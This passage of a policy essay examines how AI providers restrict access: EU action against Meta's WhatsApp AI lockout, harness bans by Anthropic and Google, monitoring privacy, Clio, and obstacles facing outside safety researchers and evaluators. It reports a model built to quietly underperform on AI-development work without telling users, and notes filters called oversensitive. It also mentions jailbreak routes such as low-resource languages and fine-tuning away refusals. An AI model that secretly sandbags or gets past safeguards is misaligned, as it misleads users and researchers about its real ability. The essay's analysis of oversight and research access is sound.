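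Italy's competition authority acted first, ordering temporary measures in December 2025 against Meta's ban on rival AI assistants in WhatsApp. The authority identified Microsoft's Copilot, OpenAI's ChatGPT, Perplexity and Luzia as affected, according to PPC Land's *EU pushes Meta toward interim measures over WhatsApp AI lockout*. The European Commission opened its own investigation that month. On 4 March 2026, Meta dropped the ban and announced a fee for rival assistants. The Commission concluded in April that the fee appeared to exclude them just as the ban had.

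On 9 June the Commission ordered Meta to restore free access on the earlier terms while the investigation continues, until June 2029 at the latest. Teresa Ribera, the EU's competition commissioner, said Meta's fee was too high for competitors to survive (Chan 2026, *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots*). Meta called the order "regulatory overreach" that would let OpenAI and other very large companies use a paid product for free. Meta appealed to the EU's General Court in August, according to its law firm, Slaughter and May.

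MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission* summarises the full decision, in which the Commission rejected Meta's argument that technical pressures justified keeping the assistants out. Meta had already weakened that argument when it became willing to readmit the assistants for a fee, which suggested that WhatsApp could work with them. A fee can be a fair response to heavy traffic, but its size should then be related to the cost of that traffic.

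The order is temporary and based on a first assessment of the evidence. The Commission has used this power only once before under its current rules, against the chipmaker Broadcom in 2019. According to Steptoe's *Must Meta open WhatsApp to competing AI assistants*, the court suspended a similar 2001 order against the data company IMS Health within months because it had serious doubts about the Commission's legal reasoning.

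To win the main case, the Commission will have to prove that rival assistants cannot do without WhatsApp and that losing access to it eliminates effective competition. Neither would be easy to prove against Anthropic or OpenAI, because customers can switch between their models. But people who misuse models can switch too, so a company that defends a restriction by pointing to alternatives weakens its own safety argument.

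### The European test of necessity and proportionality

The EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA) has the most explicit legal test for a security claim of this kind. The Act applies to gatekeepers, very large companies that the European Commission has designated because businesses depend on them to reach customers. Gatekeepers must open certain products to outsiders, but they may protect those products with measures that pass the test.

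The gatekeeper must justify a protective measure as "strictly necessary and proportionate". It has to identify a threat to something the law allows it to protect, and show that the measure addresses the threat and that no less restrictive measure would protect the product equally well. The burden on outsiders must not be excessive for the protection the measure gives. Because the gatekeeper has to supply the justification, missing evidence counts against the restriction. In Amazon's case, too, the company asking for the court's help had to show that it was likely to suffer harm.

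The test appears in three of the DMA's duties:

| Provision | What the gatekeeper must open | What it may protect |
|---|---|---|
| Article 6(4) | Its operating system, to outside apps and app stores | The integrity of the hardware and operating system |
| Article 6(7) | Features of its operating system or virtual assistant, to other companies' services and devices | The integrity of the operating system, assistant and features |
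| Article 7 | Its messaging service, to other messaging services | The integrity, security and privacy of the service |

The EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA) probably does not cover the sale of access to an AI model. It applies to ten types of service, including search engines, operating systems, messaging, cloud computing and virtual assistants, but not AI models. However, ChatGPT could plausibly count as a virtual assistant, which the law defines as software that responds to requests by giving access to other services or controlling devices. Claude and GPT could also count as cloud services when developers use them through an API. The Commission's decision to treat ChatGPT as a search engine under the Digital Services Act, a separate law, does not settle whether the DMA covers it.

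Even a designation might not help the maker of a harness or a router. None of the three duties applies to cloud services. Article 6(7) would require the owner of an assistant to let outsiders use the features its own services use. A harness maker could argue that a flat-rate subscription is such a feature, since Claude Code can use it, but a price plan is not obviously a software feature. A router that resells the model would have a weaker claim.

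The DMA did not cover Beeper Mini either, and in February 2024 the Commission decided not to designate iMessage under it. Even in the WhatsApp case, which concerns a designated service, the Commission used the EU's general ban on abusing a dominant position rather than the DMA, as PYMNTS noted.

The test's wording also fits AI misuse poorly. If an outside harness sends a request for phishing emails, the emails harm the people who receive them but don't threaten the integrity of Anthropic's servers. A version of the test written for AI would have to include misuse detection among the things a provider may protect. Otherwise, a provider could restrict access to keep its servers from crashing but not to keep its models from being used for crime, which would make little sense.

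### The test applied to AI restrictions

No law currently requires Anthropic or OpenAI to pass this test, but its questions are still a good way to judge a safety claim.

Anthropic's January 2026 block on harnesses disguised as Claude Code would be a weak safety measure. Anthropic did not claim that outside harnesses led to more misuse, and the same programs could still connect with an API key. Anthropic could also have taken the narrower step of asking developers to have their harnesses identified.

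None of this makes the block improper. Anthropic may sell a cheap subscription for its own client and charge more for other uses, and it does not need a security reason. The test matters only if a company asks people to accept the restriction for the sake of safety.

OpenAI's approval rule for routers and gateways has a stronger security case because it addresses a real weakness, shared keys. But OpenAI has not published how much harm comes through shared keys.

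Whether the rule reduces that harm depends on how strictly OpenAI enforces the duties of approved routers. The rule will have little effect on resellers that use stolen accounts.

The rule is hardest to justify when compared with narrower measures. OpenAI could admit any router that met a published standard for identifying customers and investigating abuse, but it instead requires its own approval and has published neither criteria nor a deadline. The operator of a small router can't know what to change, and if OpenAI rejects the router, outsiders can't tell whether the reason was poor safeguards or low prices. AT&T's protective device raised a similar suspicion because it addressed a real danger but also left AT&T in control of its competitors' products.

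### What regulators may not know

The best argument for leaving such decisions to the companies is that they have evidence that regulators lack. OpenAI can see attacks on its models as they happen, but publishing the details could show misusers which methods it had noticed. The most serious harms are also rare, so a company may have good reason to close an access route before anyone has used it to cause a disaster. A strict requirement to prove past harm would prevent the company from acting in time.

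Courts may have to judge security claims on little evidence. In Amazon's case, the record on a new product was thin, and an expert could not fully reproduce some of the reported flaws. That was a reasonable basis for refusing an urgent order, but it does not prove that Comet was safe. A regulator that can't check an alarming claim could easily make the opposite mistake and accept it.

Slow review is another serious problem. Full certification came nine years after the *Carterfone* decision. The Commission used its fastest procedure for the WhatsApp order and still took about six months from opening the investigation. Closed models lead open-weight ones at hacking by only months, so a restriction meant to protect that lead could lose most of its value before a regulator had finished examining the restriction.

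These arguments justify letting a company restrict access before it explains why, but they are weaker reasons for never explaining. A company could show sensitive evidence to a regulator or an independent auditor in confidence. To allow for emergencies, a restriction could take effect immediately and expire after a few months unless the company justified it. Secrecy is also a poor reason to withhold basic totals. OpenAI could publish how many accounts it banned on each access route without revealing how it caught them.

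Certification would have to work differently for AI intermediaries than it did for telephones. A laboratory could measure a telephone's voltage once, since every copy of that model would behave in much the same way, but an AI intermediary could stop checking its customers after passing an inspection. Misusers would also look for the approved intermediary with the weakest checks, while telephone certification didn't have to guard against people deliberately trying to get dangerous voltages through. An AI certificate would therefore need repeated audits and a quick way to withdraw it.

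OpenAI's rule has an advantage here, because OpenAI can act as soon as it sees a problem in a router's traffic. But OpenAI also competes with the routers by selling model access directly to their customers. An independent body could decide who qualifies, using published criteria, while OpenAI kept the power to suspend a router immediately but had to justify the suspension afterwards.

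## What restrictions cost users

Whoever decides on a restriction has to weigh any gain in detection against what honest customers lose. These customers may pay more, wrongly lose an account, give up some privacy, or lose access altogether because of where they live or who owns their employer. Monitoring is responsible for a loss only if that loss would disappear once the provider stopped looking for misuse. By that standard, the extra charge subscribers had to pay for outside harnesses in 2026 resulted from a pricing decision, while most of the privacy losses do result from monitoring.

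### The price of choosing another harness

In April 2026, Anthropic stopped letting subscriptions cover OpenClaw. Users could still run Claude in it, but Axios' *The AI agent buffet is closed* (2026) reported that they had to pay through the API or a new pay-as-you-go system. How much losing the flat price matters to users depends on how many tokens their agent uses.

An agent uses far more tokens than its user types. Anthropic explains that Claude Code sends the full conversation with every request, and sends another request each time Claude uses tools. Prompt caching, which stores the earlier part of a conversation for reuse, makes this affordable. Anthropic's *Pricing* lists Claude Opus 5.5 at $4 per million tokens of ordinary input and $0.20 per million tokens read from the cache.

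Suppose a programmer uses Opus 5.5 in an outside harness and pays by the token. The daily amounts here are invented, and the prices are Anthropic's:

| | Tokens per day | Price per million | Cost per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier conversation read from the cache | 30 million | $0.20 | $6 |
| New text written to the cache | 1 million | $5 | $5 |
| Claude's output | 0.2 million | $20 | $4 |
| Total | | | $15 |

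That comes to $300 over 20 working days. The example is fairly realistic, since Anthropic puts the average metered cost of Claude Code in large companies at about $13 per developer per active day, or $150 to $250 a month.

The $100 Max plan or the $200 Ultra plan would cover the same work in Claude Code, if it stayed within the plan's limits. Anthropic gives those limits as multiples of the limits on its cheaper Pro plan, so a customer can't work out in advance which plan would be enough.

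Since October 2026, Anthropic's *Use the Claude Agent SDK with your Claude plan* has listed monthly API credits of $100 for Max subscribers and $200 for Ultra subscribers. Anthropic's *Use Claude Code with your Pro, Max, or Ultra plan* rules out spending them in Claude Code, but they should work in an outside harness that uses the subscriber's API key.

| How the programmer pays | Plan | Metered use after credit | Total per month |
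|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code on Max | $100 | $0 | $100 |
| Claude Code on Ultra | $200 | $0 | $200 |
| Outside harness, no plan | $0 | $300 | $300 |
| Outside harness, keeping Max | $100 | $200 | $300 |
| Outside harness, keeping Ultra | $200 | $100 | $300 |

Choosing the outside harness therefore costs this programmer $100 to $200 more a month. Someone who uses Claude lightly could save money. In Anthropic's example, an hour-long coding session uses $0.50 of tokens, so 20 sessions would cost $10, half the April price of a Pro plan. An agent that worked through the night and used ten times the programmer's tokens would cost $3,000, although a subscription's limits might have stopped it long before it used that many.

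Breaks in a conversation can also raise the bill, because the cache lasts only five minutes by default for people using an API key, compared with an hour for subscribers. In a 200,000-token conversation, the old text costs $0.04 if the programmer continues after a short pause and $1 after ten minutes. Five ten-minute breaks a day would add $96 a month. The programmer could instead pay to keep the cache for an hour, which would add about $60.

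Companies have also found metered bills hard to predict. In May, Axios cited a report that ServiceNow and Uber had already used up their AI token budgets for the year.

The rules are also unsettled. In June, Anthropic paused its plan for a separate credit meter and told subscribers that third-party apps still drew on their ordinary limits. Its October update to the notice repeated this assurance for Anthropic's own developer tools but left out third-party apps. In *Log in to your Claude account*, Anthropic reserves the right to decide which third-party tools subscribers may use and to charge separately for that use. A subscriber who sets up a third-party tool today may pay nothing extra but can't count on that lasting. OpenCode has removed its support for Claude subscriptions, citing "anthropic legal requests", according to Engineer's Codex's *DevTools Summary*.

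The best defence of these changes is that users could still pay for access. VentureBeat pointed out that Anthropic never fully cut Claude off from OpenClaw, and in April Anthropic gave subscribers a one-time credit equal to a month's subscription. But the extra cost to users doesn't improve detection, since Anthropic receives the same prompts either way.

An outside harness that stores a user's login token can leak it, and a thief could then use the account. Anthropic forbids developers to collect or store such tokens and requires users to sign in through its own login process. That rule seems sensible, but it doesn't require Anthropic to ban outside harnesses, because a harness could send users to the official login page, as "Sign in with ChatGPT" does. Steering people towards API keys doesn't remove the risk, because a carelessly written harness can leak a key as easily as a login token.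 A stolen key may also cost its owner more, since API use is metered instead of sold at a flat price, unless the owner has set a spending limit.

### Customers banned by mistake or without warning

The clearest wrongful bans came from Anthropic's automated abuse filters during the January 2026 block. Anthropic called the bans an error and was reversing them within days, but did not publish how many people lost their accounts or for how long. Most users of the blocked programs kept their accounts and saw only an error message. One developer quoted by VentureBeat called this "the gentlest it could've been", since Anthropic could have banned them all or billed them at API prices.

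Google was harsher a month later. PiunikaWeb (2026) reported that Google had disabled Antigravity, its AI coding platform, for some subscribers who had connected their Antigravity logins to OpenClaw or OpenCode. Some of them paid $250 a month, and they received no warning email, grace period or obvious way to appeal. Many complained on Google's forums from around 12 to 14 February.

Google told VentureBeat that people were using outside platforms to get more Gemini tokens, which overwhelmed the service for other customers. Some users claimed to have lost their entire Google accounts, but the notice PiunikaWeb quoted covered only that service.

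In the forum thread *Antigravity / Gemini Code Assist Disabled (403 ToS Violation)*, a customer with an annual subscription had waited ten days for an answer to an appeal. Others received automated rejections. According to Engineer's Codex, one developer opened a new Google account, which was restricted immediately.

On 27 February, Google announced that it was restoring everyone's access. PiunikaWeb (2026) noted that this was more generous than an earlier hint that only "eligible" users would get back in. But Google kept the rule and named Claude Code, OpenClaw and OpenCode as prohibited tools. Anyone who wanted to use an outside coding agent needed an API key. Google also promised clear steps for restoring accounts in future. A customer locked out for two weeks of February lost about $125 of a $250 subscription, and Google doesn't appear to have announced refunds.

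Anthropic's filters led it to punish users it had not meant to punish, whereas Google's system mostly identified the users it was looking for, but Google punished them too harshly. Some of the users Google punished may not have known they were breaking a rule. In *Account Restricted Without WARNING*, one user compared using OpenClaw to reading Gmail in another company's email program.

Both companies imposed these bans to enforce price and capacity rules, not to catch fraudsters or hackers. Google was concerned about load, and it already had a less drastic remedy. In *Please stop banning paid Antigravity subscribers for using OpenClaw (Error 403)*, a subscriber asked why Google did not slow down heavy users, given that it had five-hour and weekly limits. The subscriber also argued that real abusers would just open thousands of free accounts. The January errors resulted partly from monitoring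 as well, because the abuse filters caused them.

Monitoring for serious misuse will also produce wrongful bans. Some are unavoidable if a provider acts quickly on imperfect evidence, so fast, competent appeals are very important. Blocking individual users rather than a whole app spares the app's other users. But OpenAI currently has no way to unblock a safety identifier, so a user it blocks by mistake may have no remedy except a new account.

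### What monitoring reveals about a user

Identity checks vary widely in how much information they require. In late October 2026, Anthropic lifted the five-hour usage limit for "verified" Ultra accounts. The system verifies people automatically from their account and payment history, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic取消Claude Ultra已验证账户5小时限额，周度用量限制仍保留* (2026), a report on a Chinese news site. This check requires little information that the company doesn't already have. EconoTimes' *Claude Drops Five-Hour Cap for Verified Ultra Subscribers* (2026) adds that newer accounts could remain under the limit for a time.

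Checks that require a passport or driving licence are riskier, because whoever handles the documents could leak them. In October 2025 the chat service Discord disclosed that a breach at a contractor may have exposed photos of about 70,000 users' government IDs. This kind of leak is harder to remedy than a stolen API key, because users can't replace their face or date of birth as they can a key.

Retained prompts can reveal more about a person than an ID does, since people ask models about illnesses, debts and unfinished work. The option to avoid retention is mostly limited to large customers. For example, Anthropic lets individual subscribers opt out of having their conversations used for training, but offers custom retention controls only on its Enterprise plans.

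A provider also can't guarantee that it will use stored text only to find misuse. From May to September 2025, a court order in the *New York Times*' copyright case against OpenAI required the company to preserve ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted. The order did not affect API customers with zero data retention, because OpenAI stored none of their conversations.

Telemetry usually reveals less than prompts, but it can still show when someone works and on what machine. In November 2025 OpenAI disclosed that an attacker had stolen data about some of its API customers from Mixpanel, an outside analytics company, including names, email addresses, approximate locations and browser details, but no prompts. Companies collect most data of this type to fix bugs and improve products, so not all of this loss of privacy is due to monitoring. Claude Code also sends Anthropic no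 usage metrics when a business runs it through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud, which weakens any claim that safety requires the same metrics from a hobbyist.

Safety identifiers reduce the loss of privacy somewhat, because OpenAI receives a hash instead of a name or email address. But the hash also links all the requests one person makes in the app. If one request contained a CV and another asked about a divorce, the CV might identify the person who asked about the divorce.

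Someone with a list of email addresses can sometimes work out which address was hashed. The same address always produces the same code, so they can hash every address on the list and look for a match. An ordinary computer can test millions of addresses a second. An app developer can prevent this by mixing a secret key into each hash, but then other developers can't use the codes to recognise someone that developer has banned unless they share the key.

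### What Clio can and cannot do

Some questions about misuse can be answered without identifying users. Anthropic built Clio to study how people use Claude in aggregate, and described the system in a December 2024 paper.

Clio uses a model to summarise what the user wanted in each conversation, with instructions to leave out private details. It then converts each summary into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings, and groups summaries with similar embeddings. Another model gives each group a title and a description. Clio drops groups with too few users or conversations, checks the remaining descriptions for private information, and arranges the groups into a hierarchy. An analyst can see, for instance, that many people ask for help with tax forms without reading their conversations. When Anthropic tested Clio on artificial conversations with known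 topics, Clio reconstructed the topics with 94% accuracy.

Patterns across many conversations can reveal misuse that isn't visible in any single one. Clio helped Anthropic find a network of accounts that used similar prompts to produce search engine spam, although no individual conversation broke the rules. Clio can also show which harmless subjects trigger the classifiers too often, which can help prevent wrongful bans.

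Clio is much less useful for individual cases. A misuser whose requests resemble nobody else's would fall into a group too small to keep. This minimum group size protects the privacy of someone with a rare disease, but it would also hide someone working on a rare poison. Belonging to a suspicious group doesn't prove that a particular customer did anything wrong, and Anthropic said it did not use Clio's results to penalise accounts automatically. To ban a customer, or to clear one who appeals, a reviewer has to look at that customer's own conversations, so aggregation no longer protects that customer's privacy.

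Clio therefore can't replace retained prompts, though it can reduce how often staff need to read them.

### Lawful users in the wrong place

Regional and ownership rules cut some users off entirely, including from the paid API. Anthropic's rule covers every use of Claude in an unsupported region, so an American subscriber would not be allowed to use it on a business trip to Beijing. A designer whose employer is Chinese-owned loses access at work and has no way to restore it.

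Most of the people these rules exclude are probably doing nothing harmful. Even at the state institutions Anthropic had singled out as a concern, most of the research it found was ordinary civilian science, so the share of harmless work among all excluded users is presumably higher.

Exclusion can also damage research. Some scientists in blocked regions turn to unauthorised resellers, and Zhang and colleagues found that these resellers often deliver a different model from the one advertised. A scientist who tested such a model and published the result would mislead readers about the advertised model, including readers in countries where people can buy it directly.

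Excluded users can turn to open-weight models, the best of which are Chinese and only months behind the newest models, so a Chinese company that needs help with ordinary programming may lose little. The loss is greater for people who need the newest models, such as defenders looking for security flaws before attackers do. Even those in supported countries may still lack access, because Anthropic reserves some models for organisations that have passed its verification programmes. Independent researchers may find it hard to qualify, although verification does at least consider the applicant and the intended use.

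The ownership rule makes no such distinction between applicants. Anthropic justifies it mainly on national security grounds. If a government could force a company to hand over what it learns from Claude, the good intentions of the company's staff would not prevent that. This is a serious argument for the rule, but it does not depend on monitoring, and if these customers moved to another company's model, Anthropic could no longer see their requests.

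## What restrictions cost outside research

Outside researchers help with misuse monitoring by finding harmful uses that a provider's safeguards miss and by checking whether the provider's claims about those safeguards are true. A restriction that keeps them out can therefore make monitoring worse, even if the provider sees more of its own traffic as a result.

Some failures are hard for a provider to find alone. The malicious routers that Liu and colleagues found would not have shown up in a provider's own logs. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) lists many failures that researchers found in models already on sale. For example, requests in languages with little training data got past the safeguards, and customers could use a company's own fine-tuning service, which adapts a model to new examples, to remove the model's refusals.

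Checking a company's claims is harder. Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, points out that neither governments nor independent researchers can validate companies' internal safety tests, because the companies do not release reproducible evaluations. The *AI Safety Index* (2026), a review of nine leading AI companies by the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, found no mention of any of them commissioning an independent review of its own tests for dangerous capabilities in its flagship model.

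### How restrictions reach researchers

A researcher can only find out whether a model will help with a crime by asking it to. OpenAI's usage policies forbid "unsolicited safety testing", and in 2024 Longpre and colleagues found that the terms of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and others prohibited much of this work. The terms also let the companies close a researcher's account without giving a reason or hearing an appeal.

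The 2024 paper reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and the image company Midjourney suspended accounts during public-interest research. Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist who was showing that its model reproduced copyrighted images. The artist lost hundreds of dollars in subscriptions, and bans on credit cards and email addresses made it difficult to open new accounts.

This evidence comes from the researchers' own experience and conversations with colleagues, so it does not show how common suspensions were. OpenAI's enforcement was often lax, but the threat of suspension alone may influence what people study. Some researchers chose milder tests than they thought the risks deserved. Many worked on Meta's open-weight Llama models, partly because nobody could suspend them for testing a copy on their own computer. As a result, the closed models that most people use may have had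 less scrutiny.

Regional blocks also exclude researchers. Zhang and colleagues warn that those who turn to shadow APIs may publish safety results about the wrong model.

Governments can impose similar limits. In June 2026, days after announcing Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic took them offline to comply with a US directive that barred foreign nationals from using them. O'Brien (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* that two weeks later the government let a small group of security defenders and infrastructure companies use Mythos 5. Meanwhile, OpenAI offered GPT-5.6 Sol only to government-approved customers and said this should not become the norm. In September, Google withheld its most powerful model, Gemini 4 Argon, from the public for safety reasons, according to AFP's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns*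 (2026). Such limits may well keep a dangerous model from people who would misuse it, but they also prevent most researchers from testing it.

OpenAI's approval rule for intermediaries could make it harder to compare models. A researcher can use a router to test whether one jailbreak works on several companies' models. If a small router loses access to GPT models, the researcher has to open a separate account with OpenAI and adapt the test to it. The extra work could stop a student project, though it would only inconvenience a well-funded laboratory. A website where the public can compare several models' answers would also seem to need approval, since it lets third parties use the models directly.

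### Weakening a model without telling the user

A restriction can also undermine research without denying anyone access. Anthropic disclosed in the 319-page system card for Fable 5 that the model would be less effective at helping people develop frontier language models, including with work such as building training infrastructure. Anthropic did not plan to tell users when this happened. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you’ll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes Anthropic's reasons: recent models can speed up their own development, and the limit would avoid helping "the actors most willing to violate" its terms.

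Fortune (2026) reported Anthropic's estimate that the limit would affect about 0.03% of traffic, but most of those requests would presumably come from people who build or study language models. A researcher testing how much Claude could speed up AI development might have mistaken its weakened answers for its real ability, and so underestimated an important safety risk.

AI safety experts who usually sided with Anthropic joined the protests. Willison (2026) noted in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* that Anthropic apologised within days and said it would make the limit visible. Visible limits are much less harmful to research because a tester can count the affected answers and report them separately. In Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, the model researcher Nathan Lambert found Fable's cybersecurity and biology filters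 oversensitive but defended Anthropic's right to use them because users are notified when the filters are triggered.

### The proposal for a safe harbour

In a 2024 paper, Longpre and colleagues asked AI companies to make two voluntary commitments to people who test models in good faith. The first is a legal safe harbour, a promise not to sue them, and the second is a technical safe harbour, a promise to make reasonable efforts not to penalise their accounts.

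The legal promise would cover claims under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the American hacking law that Amazon used against Perplexity, and under a copyright law that forbids bypassing technical protections. In return, researchers would have to avoid harming users, leave other people's data alone, report flaws promptly and usually keep the details confidential for up to 90 days. A company could not be the sole judge of whether someone had acted in good faith, which Meta's and Anthropic's policies allowed at the time. The promise would not protect anyone from criminal charges.

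This should do little to weaken a provider's misuse monitoring. The provider can still investigate and block a suspicious account, and a fraudster who breaks the rules gets no protection by claiming to be a researcher. A promise to leave accounts open would weaken monitoring more, because a provider may have to decide within hours whether someone asking for malware is a tester.

Companies have good reasons to be cautious. A researcher's test prompt can be identical to a criminal's, so a classifier that allows one will also allow the other. Anthropic found that fraudsters already sign up through security research programmes. More would do so if a provider exempted everyone who claimed to be a researcher.

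Longpre and colleagues suggest two ways around this. Universities, nonprofits or a public research body could vet researchers in advance, give them access through the organisation's API keys, and take responsibility for any misuse under those keys. Alternatively, a company could keep its usual checks but offer a transparent appeal, preferably with independent reviewers, and restore accounts it had wrongly suspended.

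Vetting in advance would work better for tests that are almost certain to trigger a ban. A university key would have the same weakness as a router's shared key, but safety identifiers would largely solve this, because a university can identify its researchers. Appeals would suit people without an institution, provided the company answers quickly.

In response to an early draft of the proposal, OpenAI extended its safe harbour to research on model vulnerabilities and academic research on model safety, though the paper describes the scope as somewhat unclear. The current ban on "unsolicited safety testing" leaves cautious researchers similarly unsure whether their work is allowed.

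The broadest attempt since then came from HackerOne, which runs bug bounties (rewards for reporting flaws). SiliconANGLE's *HackerOne launches Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor* (2026) reported the launch in January 2026. According to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*, companies that join promise not to take legal action over good-faith research and to support researchers if others sue them over authorised work. HackerOne acted because it was unclear how far a 2022 Justice Department policy against charging good-faith security researchers applied to AI. Joining is voluntary, and a promise not to sue does not by itself stop a company from closing a researcher's account.

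### Reporting a flaw

A researcher who finds a failure also needs to tell the right people. The 2025 paper *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, also led by Longpre, argued that outsiders need better ways to report flaws in AI systems. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) then surveyed 12 existing reporting systems and presented their own.

The survey found that many AI researchers did not know OpenAI and Anthropic had reporting channels. Only three of the 12 systems accepted anonymous reports. One OpenAI form had seven fields, while a form from MITRE, an American research organisation, had 53. A short form encourages people to report but may not give the company enough information to reproduce the problem.

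Developers told the researchers that they need to know which version of a model failed, and whether the person used it through the website, the API or another company's product, such as Cursor. Most forms recorded only the model's name or left the rest to an open text box. If companies always asked how the person used the model, they could learn whether their safeguards fail more often in other companies' products.

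The *FLARE-AI* survey found little evidence that developers pass the flaw reports they receive to competitors, even when the same flaw probably affects both. If a researcher reports a jailbreak to OpenAI and OpenAI fixes it, a misuser can still try the same jailbreak on another company's model unless someone has warned that company too.

FLARE-AI is designed to make flaws in AI systems easier to report. It starts with three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could use it maliciously, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. It directs people with such material to the proper authorities, since even possessing the evidence can be a crime. Other reporters have to fill in only six fields and can then send one report to several developers, security agencies and databases. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google helped with the design, and several recipients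 have promised to connect to it. The researchers have tested prototypes with experts but have not yet measured whether FLARE-AI leads people to report more flaws or companies to fix them faster.

Bug bounties are the form of outside testing that companies have adopted most readily. The Future of Life Institute compared their terms as of June 2026:

| Company | What the programme covers | Who can take part | Top reward | What researchers can disclose |
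|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Harmful biology answers, security flaws | Members of a private programme | $35,000 | That the programme exists and that they took part |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | Biological risks, April to June 2026 | People invited or accepted | $25,000 | Nothing about prompts, answers or findings |
| Google | AI flaws and abuse | Almost anyone | $20,000 | Findings, after notifying Google |
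| Meta | Privacy and security flaws | Anyone | $30,000 | Findings, after giving Meta reasonable time |
| xAI | Security flaws, but not model behaviour | HackerOne users | $20,000 | Findings, once xAI closes the report |

The index found no public programme at DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud or Mistral. Anthropic and OpenAI pay well for the failures that matter most to biological misuse, so these bounties probably improve their safeguards. But the confidentiality terms prevent the public from using the results to check how well the safeguards work, so a company could pay for 20 successful jailbreaks and still describe its defences as strong.

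Anthropic's general policy on security flaws is less strict. CyberScoop quotes it as supporting researchers' right to disclose the flaws they find, as long as they coordinate the timing with Anthropic. A short delay is reasonable, because publishing a working jailbreak before the company can fix it would help people misuse the model.

### Secure access for outside evaluators

An evaluator may need more than an ordinary account to test a model before its release, switch off its safety filters or look at its internal workings. In *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) examined what could go wrong when a company allows this. They work with RUSI, a British defence and security think tank, and Google supported the project. The paper draws on 39 experts, including evaluators, cybersecurity specialists, policy researchers and staff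 of AI companies, many of whom met in three online workshops between October and December 2025.

The paper uses three levels of access. With black-box access, an evaluator can only send prompts and read answers. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probabilities the model gives to possible next words, and may allow fine-tuning. White-box access covers everything, including the weights and training data.

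The paper also defines seven types of access and rates the security risks of each as low, medium or high. A high rating means the attack would be significantly harder without that access. The table lists only the high ratings, with training and evaluation data on separate rows, as in the paper's ratings.

| Type of access | What the evaluator might get | Risks rated high |
|---|---|---|
| Queries | Answers and refusals | Jailbreaks |
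| Reading model internals | Weights and activations | Theft of the model, accidental exposure |
| Changing model internals | Fine-tuning, control of safety features | Tampering, jailbreaks, use in real attacks, access that outlasts the evaluation |
| Configuration | System prompts and settings | None |
| Training data | Samples and methods | Copying how the company built the model, accidental exposure |
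| Evaluation data | Test results and threat models | Accidental exposure |
| Tools and environment | Code execution and network access | Access that outlasts the evaluation |
| Computing infrastructure | Server and network details | Stolen credentials, access that outlasts the evaluation |

These ratings are expert judgements, and Hurel and colleagues acknowledge that some of the threats are hypothetical. They still help separate requests to keep an account from requests for a model's weights. Anyone who pays for an account can already send queries, so letting a known researcher keep one after a suspicious test adds little risk. Giving the same researcher the weights is far riskier, because a thief who copied them could run the model without any monitoring.

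Hurel and colleagues match the risks with precautions such as isolated testing environments, credentials that expire automatically, session logs and security training. They also recommend safe-harbour terms for good-faith research. They want companies and evaluators to agree on common definitions of access, develop shared practices for granting and withdrawing it, and revise the ratings as evidence of real incidents accumulates.

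The paper does not say how much access a given evaluation needs. It rates what a company might lose by granting access, but not what the public might lose if the company refuses. A company could therefore use the ratings to justify a refusal, although the paper explicitly argues against blanket restrictions.

Session logs can also conflict with testing. If a company keeps an evaluator's test questions, it could train its next model to pass them. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI bars companies from undermining outside evaluations by storing or analysing the test traffic without permission. Google DeepMind told the institute that it does not log or keep evaluators' prompts and answers, though some evaluators agree to share them. OpenAI offers zero data retention for testing before release when technically possible. Both companies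 are evidently willing to keep fewer records when they know and trust the person testing.

### Whether approved programmes are enough

Approved evaluators can learn things about monitoring that no one could learn from an ordinary account. For its work on GPT-5.5, the British government's AI Security Institute received prototype safeguards from OpenAI, along with the design of the company's monitoring system, its policy on biological content and the reasoning of its monitoring models. An outsider would need this kind of access to judge whether the monitoring works.

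Few people get this kind of access, however. The Future of Life Institute's index lists five organisations that tested GPT-5.5, three that tested Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and one, the British institute, that tested Claude Opus 4.7. It found no details of outside testing before release for xAI, DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud or Mistral, and Z.ai said it had commissioned none. A small group of specialists may be very good at testing whether a model helps with weapons or hacking, but they are less likely to notice a safeguard that fails in a language none of them speaks.

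OpenAI also has a network of outside testers who apply to join. CyberScoop reported that OpenAI decides when to use them and which tests to give them, and that some members spend as little as five to ten hours a year on this work. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme gives vetted security researchers more permissive models, but Hurel and colleagues point out that it does not cover other fields.

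Even the chosen evaluators get little time. The longest continuous access that OpenAI or Google DeepMind reported giving one before release was between two and three weeks. That may be enough to test whether a model refuses dangerous requests, but it is too short to see how monitoring treats an account whose owner spreads an attack over several months. The hacktivist who used stolen Claude keys in 2026 was active for a month, longer than any of these evaluations. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) found that evaluators typically get limited access, information and time, which makes them more likely to miss dangerous abilities.

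The companies also have a say in what evaluators publish. OpenAI lets them publish freely about released models, but they need its approval to publish results from pre-release tests. It also has the final say on what goes in its own system cards. Google DeepMind publishes its own summaries, and Anthropic may review and redact evaluators' reports. Academic partnerships with AI companies also typically require corporate approval before publication, according to *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025). Some redaction is justified when a report explains how to make a weapon or defeat a safeguard, but the company whose safeguard failed should not be the only judge of what to remove.

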